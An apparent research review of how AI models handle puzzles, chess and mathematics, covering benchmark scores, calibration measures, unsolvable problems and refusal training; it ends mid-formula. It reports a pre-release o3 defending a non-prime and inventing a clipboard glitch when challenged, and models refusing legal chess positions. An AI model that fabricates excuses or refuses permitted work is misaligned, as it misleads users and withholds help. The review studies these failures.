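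People working alone with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' accuracy on one try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test the same people repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

The interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

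The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. The two best scores come from different effort settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison:

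| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model on the same games. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything when its earlier reasoning was preserved, even at the lowest settings, but it did much worse with only its own notes, and the gap reached 80 points at low effort. The Standard score therefore depends heavily on how well the model writes notes for itself, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI's announcement gives only the 99.9% score, with a footnote about the harness.

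At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### What predicts failure?

Models might fail because a puzzle requires too many exact steps, has an unfamiliar form, or depends on perception, or because they have no way to check their answers. None of these explanations fits every case. Perception explains much of the difficulty with picture puzzles. For text puzzles, the amount of searching required and the lack of a checker fit the results better than the number of steps or an unfamiliar form.

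The number of steps matters most when a model can't write them out. Davis and colleagues trained copies of a small language model to fill in Sudokus without any reasoning. The models got 98.6% right with one blank cell, 55.9% with 16 and 8.7% with 32. For models that can reason first, the length of the solution is a poor predictor of difficulty. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in difficulty, while the solution's compressibility (roughly, how regular it is) explained about 39%.

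The Tower of Hanoi fits this pattern. Lawsen points out that models could make more than 100 of its moves, because a simple rule determines each one, yet struggled with much shorter planning problems. Other puzzles require the solver to try something, find that it fails and go back. Lin and colleagues counted how often a standard solver hit such dead ends in each logic grid, and most models struggled once the count passed 20. Chess can be hard in both ways, because a model has to keep track of the board and may also have to consider and reject many replies, even in a three-move combination.

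Unfamiliar puzzle formats seem to matter less than they did in 2025. The latest models solved nearly all of the Snowflake Sudokus, which are much rarer than ordinary ones. But these puzzles were probably just easier, since the models needed only a few thousand tokens for each, compared with tens of thousands for each ordinary Sudoku. GPT-6 Astra also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests models on a more varied mix of human-written puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a sample. It did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, though it may have seen some of the puzzles in training.

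A small change to a familiar puzzle can still mislead a model. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. A chess model could make the same kind of mistake if it saw a standard back-rank mate and missed that one pawn had moved.

Perception can't explain failures at Sudoku, logic grids or chess when the model receives the puzzle as text. Perception matters a great deal when the puzzle is a picture, and longer reasoning helps much less with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

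Models' visual accuracy depends on the task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting separate regions in a picture. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests understanding of where objects are in a scene and how movement changes their positions, GPT-6 Astra did better than people. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

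Access to a checker can greatly improve a model's score. Waugh let models place marks on the board and ask a program which rules they had broken. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's score rose from 20.2% to 56.0%, while that of Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on, rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. The models also had many more turns in this set-up, so the checker may not account for all of the improvement.

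In ZebraLogic, GPT-4o could often produce the right answer to a logic grid puzzle, but the researchers had no equally good way to identify it without the answer key. The model solved 31.7% of the puzzles on one try. When the researchers took 128 answers to each puzzle and used the key to pick the best, the figure rose to 69.1%. Choosing by majority vote gave only 37.6%. Asking the model to look for its own mistakes raised its one-try score to 33.0%, and a second round of checking lowered it to 32.1%.

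Some properties are also much easier to check than others. In the mazes, a solver can easily confirm that a path reaches the goal, but must consider the whole maze to know that no shorter path exists. The models' most common error was a path that reached the goal but was too long. Similarly, in chess, the leading models now make very few illegal moves but still often miss the best move.

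## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

GPT-4o could often solve logic grids, but asking it to look for its own mistakes barely helped. A model that could tell which of its answers were doubtful would be much more useful, because people could check those and rely on the rest. Current models can do this to some extent, since their stated confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but on hard problems it is often far too high.

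### Scoring ten answers

A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and the same holds at every other level. Suppose a model solves ten chess puzzles and gives a percentage with each move (invented numbers):

| Stated confidence | Puzzles | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30 points |

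The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, or bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b \rvert = 0.4(0.15) + 0.4(0.20) + 0.2(0.30) = 0.20$$

The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the two answers at 20%, where the model was underconfident, count the same way as the others do. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence would be 68% and accuracy 60%. The ECE would fall to 0.08, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel out.

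The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{0.84 + 1.16 + 0.68}{10} = 0.268$$

The three numbers on top are the totals for the three rows of the table. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while a right one adds only 0.01. Lower scores are better. A model that stated 50% every time would always score 0.25, and this model did slightly worse. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a model with a 60% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 60%.

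A model can have a good ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy, which would be 60% for every puzzle in the example. This would also improve the Brier score to 0.24, but nobody could tell which moves to check. Researchers therefore report a third number, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten answers above score 0.625.

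### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentages often vary little. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that one ordinary model gave more than 80% of its trivia answers a confidence of either 85% or 95%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports similar clusters on coding problems, where right and wrong answers received the same few values.

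A model's stated confidence may also not measure its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to give their answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, both in four reasoning models and in four others.

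Token probabilities measure how strongly a model favours an answer as it writes it. In the four non-reasoning models Kumaran tested, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. They become less reliable after a model writes out its reasoning. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that written reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option even when that option was wrong.

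Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting matching answers measures its consistency. This takes many times more compute than asking once, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it misreads the same row of a FEN line on all 20 attempts, it may well give the same bad move 20 times and score 100% for consistency.

Researchers can also train a probe, like those that recovered board positions, to predict whether a model's answer will be right. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed just by recognising hard questions. For example, a probe that gave every expert chess puzzle a low score would have a good AUROC without detecting any mistakes in the model's analysis.

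### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known early result is OpenAI's 2023 report that the pretrained GPT-4 model was very well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions but became less so after reinforcement learning from human preferences. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give the pretrained model's ECE as 0.7. That must be a percentage, or 0.007 on the scale used here, since they call it much lower than the ECE of every newer model they tested.

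Pretraining favours calibration because it scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration should therefore be small at the end of pretraining. Rewards based on people's preferences or on whether the final answer was right are not proper scoring rules, and they can encourage guessing.

OpenAI's result was about the probabilities that pretrained GPT-4 assigned to answer options. It doesn't show that the model could have accurately stated its confidence as a percentage, so it isn't directly comparable with most of the recent research, which asks models to do that.

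### Mathematics and logic

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 questions from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model estimated its chance of success before trying a problem, solved it, and then estimated the chance that its answer was right:

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
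| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude could not predict which mathematics problems it would solve, but afterwards it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. On logic puzzles, seeing its own solution made its calibration worse. After solving the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.313 and Claude had 0.456, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% every time.

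Whether models are overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, using an analysis registered in advance. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic games from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. The paper points out that this can happen without any bias towards confidence, because confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. A finding that a model is overconfident may therefore reflect the difficulty of the test as much as the model itself.

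ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of famous books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

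Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped identify its errors. But a quarter of the questions were designed to be unanswerable. Recognising those is probably easier than noticing a mistake in a puzzle solution of its own, so the score may overstate how well the model can spot such mistakes.

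Calibration may be hard to measure on easier mathematics. *DirEAG* (2026) used mid-sized models for its tests on school word problems because the strongest models might make too few mistakes there.

### Chess

There seems to be no good study of whether models' stated confidence in chess moves matches how often those moves are right.

The closest is by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, who asked models for a confidence score with each answer on a benchmark that includes chess. These are the results when the models received the games as text:

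| Model | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.2% | 0.106 | 0.857 |
| o4-mini | 58.3% | 0.309 | 0.835 |
| o1 | 51.0% | 0.425 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0% | 0.460 | 0.745 |

GPT-4.1 got only half of the questions right, yet its average stated confidence was about 97% if its calibration errors were all on the side of overconfidence. The table combines puzzles, in which the model has to find a move, with easier questions. The models solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles, and the researchers describe only o3 as even moderately calibrated on them. The high AUROC figures could come largely from models giving lower confidence to puzzles than to the easier questions, which wouldn't help anyone decide which moves to trust.

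*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures after giving the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of those pieces was royal. Four other configurations, including one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

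Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated model in ConfidenceBench, so it isn't typical. The task may also have been close to impossible. Even a program with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat a uniform guess once the rules no longer determined where the royal piece was. That difficulty could explain the wrong guesses but not the high confidence, since a calibrated model would rarely have reported confidence above 50%. The experiment also measures confidence about a hidden fact, whereas in ordinary chess everything is visible and a model's uncertainty should be about its own calculation.

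### Does longer reasoning help?

Studies of whether reasoning improves calibration seem to conflict. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3, are all identical to three decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the advantage. On trivia questions, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 was right about as often as the ordinary version (73% against 72%), but its expected calibration error was lower, at 0.042 against 0.129.

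The researchers also interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. It got significantly worse when they removed the passages in which a model considered alternatives or backtracked on an earlier step.

Other studies found that more reasoning made overconfidence worse. In *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident climate experts were in various statements. Its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget rose from zero to 384 tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, starts unsure of a fact and gradually becomes confident in a wrong answer. In longer traces, such answers tended to appear earlier and recur more often,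 frequently with invented details.

Mei and colleagues found both effects in the same models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On very hard science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. But on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average stated confidence, so longer reasoning made these models more confident in answers that stayed wrong.

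Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles with short reasoning and states 85% confidence in every answer, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. With longer reasoning, it solves 80 and states 92% confidence in every answer, and the ECE falls to 0.12. Its calibration has improved on average, but it now states 92% confidence in its 20 wrong answers instead of 85%, so people who see one of those answers are worse off.

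The kind of task probably matters too. Extra reasoning can uncover a mistake in a puzzle, because everything needed to check the answer is in the question. It can't supply a fact the model never learned, though it can produce more text in favour of a guess. Consistent with this, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on problems with several solutions, while models that reasoned briefly missed more of the solutions but stayed confident. The benefit may level off, however. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

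Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws and estimate the chance that the answer was right. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Unreported doubt and missing doubt

A model can give a confident wrong answer whether or not its internal probabilities show doubt. In the back-rank example, the model that called its king move "100 percent certain" had given it a probability of only 53%. The model that misread the FEN line and placed a black pawn on h6 was right to reject the mate in the position as it had read it, and its internal probabilities may show no sign of the error.

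Researchers can check whether a model has information about its likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect by comparing that confidence with a probe's estimate. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes to estimate confidence from the internal numbers of two open reasoning models, read between the reasoning and the answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. On one of the hardest sets, Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, and the ECE was 0.661 for its stated confidence and 0.075 for the probe. Fine-tuning a model to state the probe's figures removed most of the error, so the original model evidently had information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

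That information was mostly about which questions the model could answer. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, and picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. When transferred to mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages were no longer accurate.

For puzzles, a signal that a particular solution has gone wrong would be more valuable, and there is some evidence of one in mathematics. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe on a small reasoning model and could predict whether its next intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. The probe may work partly by detecting hard problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* checked for this and found that, early in the reasoning, internal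 numbers added little to predictions of correctness across questions once difficulty was known, though they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Showing that a model has no signal at all is harder, because a better probe might find one. Ministral-3-8B, the other model that Xi and colleagues tested, came close to having none on the set where Qwen3-14B did badly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.531, barely better than chance, and the probe reached only 0.628.

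## What happens when a puzzle has no solution?

Some chess puzzles promise a solution that doesn't exist, usually by mistake and occasionally as a test. The right response is to reject the question. Here is the back-rank position with one change, Black's h-pawn on h6 instead of h7:

`6k1/5pp1/7p/8/8/8/8/4R1K1`

Suppose the task is to find White's mate in one. Rook to e8 is still check, but the king can now step to h7. No other white move gives check, so there is no mate in one.

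A model that relies on familiar patterns will probably give a wrong answer when a puzzle has no solution. In puzzle books, positions labelled "mate in one" nearly always have one, and rook to e8 is the usual answer when a king sits on g8 behind its own pawns. Both patterns lead the model to answer rook to e8, even when the king can escape. To answer correctly, the model has to check the king's escape squares and then contradict the person who asked.

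Rook to e8 is a reasonable move, since it gives check and loses nothing. The only error is the claim that it is mate, and a program that checked only whether the move was legal would miss it.

Ordinary chess benchmarks rarely test how models handle puzzles with no solution. Epoch AI's puzzles, for example, all have a solution, so models never have a reason to reject one. If an impossible puzzle gets into a test by accident, as the unsolvable river crossings did, the scoring may count it as a failure when a model correctly says there is no solution.

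### Kelsey Piper's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper had a private test in which she gave models a complicated middlegame position with the words "mate in one", although the position had no mate in one. She revealed the test in April 2025 because a model had finally passed it: OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini at high reasoning effort. Sutton (2025), in *Question the Premise*, quotes her view that an AI that can't question its premises "will always be limited", as will one that insists on its own wrong answers.

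Sutton thinks that models are gullible mostly because of their architecture, but that seven minutes of reasoning was apparently enough to overcome this. That is plausible, since seven minutes is long enough to try every check and find how the king escapes each one.

One private test is weak evidence, though. A single pass could be luck, and a model that always answered "there is no mate" would pass, so the test also needs similar positions that do contain a mate. Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest on current models. They read positions much better than models from early 2025 did, and the best would probably pass, but false premises still sometimes mislead them, as in Humanity's First Exam.

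A model can also double down on a wrong answer when challenged. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by thezvi, quotes a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 by the research group Transluce. Asked for a random prime number, o3 gave one that was divisible by 3. When challenged, it claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it in a clipboard glitch.

### Illegal positions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 illegal chess positions. A program generated them from six patterns, such as two white kings, no black king, or a white pawn on the first row, where no white pawn can stand. The prompt instructed the models to check each position first and, if it was illegal, to describe the violation instead of evaluating the position. Any numerical evaluation counted as a failure.

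The models also evaluated legal positions with the same instructions, so the study's counts show how often they declined to evaluate those. The last column covers 4,000 requests per model:

| Model | Illegal positions rejected | Legal positions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 14% to 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 8% to 18% |
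| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 7% |

(Two of the figures are ranges because the counts for legal positions don't separate refusals from technical failures. Technical failures also lowered Kimi's rejection rate, which was 80.6% of the illegal positions it answered.)

Gemini rejected the most illegal positions, but it declined at least one in seven legal ones. GPT-5.1 arguably did better, since it rejected almost as many illegal positions and declined far fewer legal ones. The prompt allowed models to decline a legal position if they were uncertain, so not every refusal in the last column is a mistake.

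One position was illegal because White had a pawn on g1. Gemini correctly identified the problem. Claude called the position equal, GPT-5.1 put White 250 centipawns ahead, and DeepSeek put White 10,000 ahead. Stockfish also gave a score of 511, but it had not been set to check the position first.

Hu and colleagues warn that some of the labels are wrong. One of the six patterns places two kings and two rooks at random and labels both kings as in check. Such a position is illegal if the side that has just moved is in check, as it is in only 25 of the 81 positions. Another pattern is labelled as having an invalid *en passant* square, but the square is invalid in only 33 of 67. All 500 positions still fail a standard program's validity check, but in nearly all of the 90 without the labelled violation, the FEN line lists castling rights or an *en passant* square that doesn't fit the pieces, which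 is much easier to overlook than a second king.

Those two patterns can't account for all the failures. They contain 148 positions, but DeepSeek gave numerical evaluations for 279, so at least 131 of its failures came from the four patterns with more blatant violations. At least 74 of Grok's failures did too. The other models' failures could mostly come from the subtler cases, although Claude and GPT-5.1 both missed the pawn on g1.

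The comparison between models is also limited because Gemini reasoned before answering, while the other five ran without reasoning. A provider's software might also have filtered out some illegal positions before they reached the model. All six models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

### Legal positions that models call illegal

A model can reject a position correctly only if it reads the position correctly. Hu and colleagues tested this too, by changing positions in ways that shouldn't affect how a model judges them. The original back-rank position, for example, has a left-right mirror image:

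`1k6/ppp5/8/8/8/8/8/1K1R4`

The mate is now rook from d1 to d8, and nothing else about the puzzle has changed. Another test swaps the two sides, which should reverse the sign of the evaluation. A third rotates the board by 180 degrees, so a piece on a1 goes to h8. This works only without pawns, because pawns move in one direction. A fourth keeps the position the same but describes it in words instead of FEN.

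Each test had 500 pairs of positions. A pair counted as consistent if the two evaluations agreed to within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop:

| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| FEN line replaced by words | Grok 4.1 Fast, 54.2% | GPT-5.1, 97.4% |
| Sides swapped | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32.2% | DeepSeek Chat, 77.4% |
| Left-right mirror | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.2% | DeepSeek Chat, 76.0% |
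| Rotation by 180 degrees | DeepSeek Chat, 1.6% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 10.6% |

In one of the swapped pairs, Claude gave both positions −450 centipawns, although the advantage had passed from Black to White.

All six models failed the rotation test, often by rejecting legal positions. They declined 1,367 of 3,000 requests to evaluate a rotated position, compared with 355 for the same positions before rotation. Of the refusals for rotated positions, 818 included the claim that one side had more than one king, but every rotated position had exactly one king of each colour. These hallucinated kings resemble the invented bishop in the earlier back-rank example.

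The researchers suspect that the models have learned to read FEN lines in their usual form, with Black's back rows first and White's last. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stands on row 7 or 8. The original positions were also strange, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing the pawns. In 223 pairs, the original had castling rights that the rotated version lacked, so the two weren't exactly equivalent. But these oddities can't easily explain why refusals nearly quadrupled after rotation.

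Average errors don't reflect most of these failures, because they include only pairs in which the model gave both positions ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap between rotated and original positions, at 2,531 centipawns across 366 pairs, while DeepSeek's average of 997 was based on only 32 pairs.

The models also reported forced mates that probably didn't exist. Stockfish's fairly shallow search had found no forced mate in any position in the rotation, mirror and side-swapping tests, but Gemini reported one in 578 of its 2,376 scores, compared with 10 of 2,822 for GPT-5.1. Of the six models, Gemini was the best at rejecting illegal positions but also the most likely to report a mate that the engine hadn't found.

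### Mathematics problems with something missing

Removing a few words can make a mathematics problem unanswerable. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example in which consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. The numbers must be 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. If the problem doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, they could also be 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model given this version assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

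*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some are mathematics and science problems with everything removed except the final question. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample.

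Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, used problems that were flawed by accident. Mathematicians had written them for a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and the organisers rejected them because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model got credit only for identifying the flaw. These are some of the results, averaged over three attempts at each problem:

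| Model | 340 solvable problems | 99 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

How well a model solved problems was a poor predictor of how well it spotted flawed ones. GLM-5, an open-weight model, did best on the flawed problems, although it solved only a third as many of the solvable ones as Gemini 3 Pro. It identified the flaw at least once in three attempts on 73.7% of the flawed problems, and it often noticed a flaw on one attempt but missed it on another. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores on the solvable problems but didn't reliably help with the flawed ones.

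These flaws may be hard to spot, since the people who wrote the problems had missed them. The researchers also tested teams of people, but only on solvable problems, so there is no human score to compare with the 49.5%.

Refusal rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. In AbstentionBench, an answer with a caveat can count as an abstention. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), the judge scores the model's final position, so a response that expresses doubt but then tries to solve the problem counts as an attempt. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs each of its 800 unanswerable mathematics questions with an answerable one about the same operation, which makes it possible to detect a model that refuses everything. Some of the unanswerable questions ask for solutions that don't exist, such as a real number whose square is −4. "There is none" is a complete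 answer to these questions, as it is to the altered back-rank puzzle.

### How reinforcement learning affects refusals

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on and found that the reasoning models noticed missing information less often, abstaining 24% less on average. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it answered more problems correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

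Both models had learned from other models' written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers have more direct evidence from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. It abstained less often after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

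Shi and colleagues tested the effect by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had solutions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, one model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or below. The models were already poor at refusing before training, and training made them worse.

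The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training, using the researchers' own unanswerable problems and MATH-500, a standard set of solvable ones:

| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, mixed training | MATH-500, ordinary training | MATH-500, mixed training |
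|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 70% | 70% |

The smallest model hardly changed, but it did learn to refuse when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Mixed training reduced accuracy more on a set of 40 competition problems, by 3 to 10 points. Still, reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce refusals. It did so here because the reward never favoured them.

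Shi and colleagues also argue that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because three of them then refused 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions. That conclusion goes too far, because all the answerable questions in their tests were about mathematics or physics, and the models might only have learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Are models just following the prompt?

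The instruction "Find the mate in one" implies that a mate in one exists, and a person who trusted the source might search for a long time before doubting that. Some of the failures may therefore come from models following the prompt.

There is some evidence that models can recognize when a problem has no answer and still give one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions given before the question) described when to abstain. They also found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

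But obedience to the prompt can't explain every error. Shi and colleagues' prompts explicitly allowed "I don't know", but after ordinary training the models almost never used it. Hu and colleagues told models to reject illegal positions, yet DeepSeek evaluated more than half of them. Models also rejected some legal positions because they misread the board as having kings that weren't there.

Even a model that assumes the puzzle has a solution can answer truthfully, for example by saying that rook to e8 comes closest but the king escapes to h7.

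A small experiment with the altered back-rank position could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask some copies of a model to find the mate in one and ask others whether there is one. A model that invents a mate only when told to find it is probably deferring to the prompt. If it also claims a mate when asked the neutral question, it has more likely misread the board or relied on the familiar pattern. The test would also need to include the original position, with the pawn on h7, so that a model couldn't pass by always answering no.

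## Why are wrong answers stated with confidence?

When a model is unsure of a chess move, it usually gives a definite answer instead of saying so. The best-developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, who released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 that included an experiment. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that developers then score models in a way that rewards guessing. This explains the guessing better than it explains the confident wording.

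### From recognising errors to making them

Writing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones, because a model that writes freely has to avoid every false statement it could write. Kalai and colleagues express this as an inequality.

They start with a collection of plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors, and assume that the training data contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common in the test as in real writing, and half are errors picked at random. The model doesn't take this test in words. A text counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The result is

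$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the threshold sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
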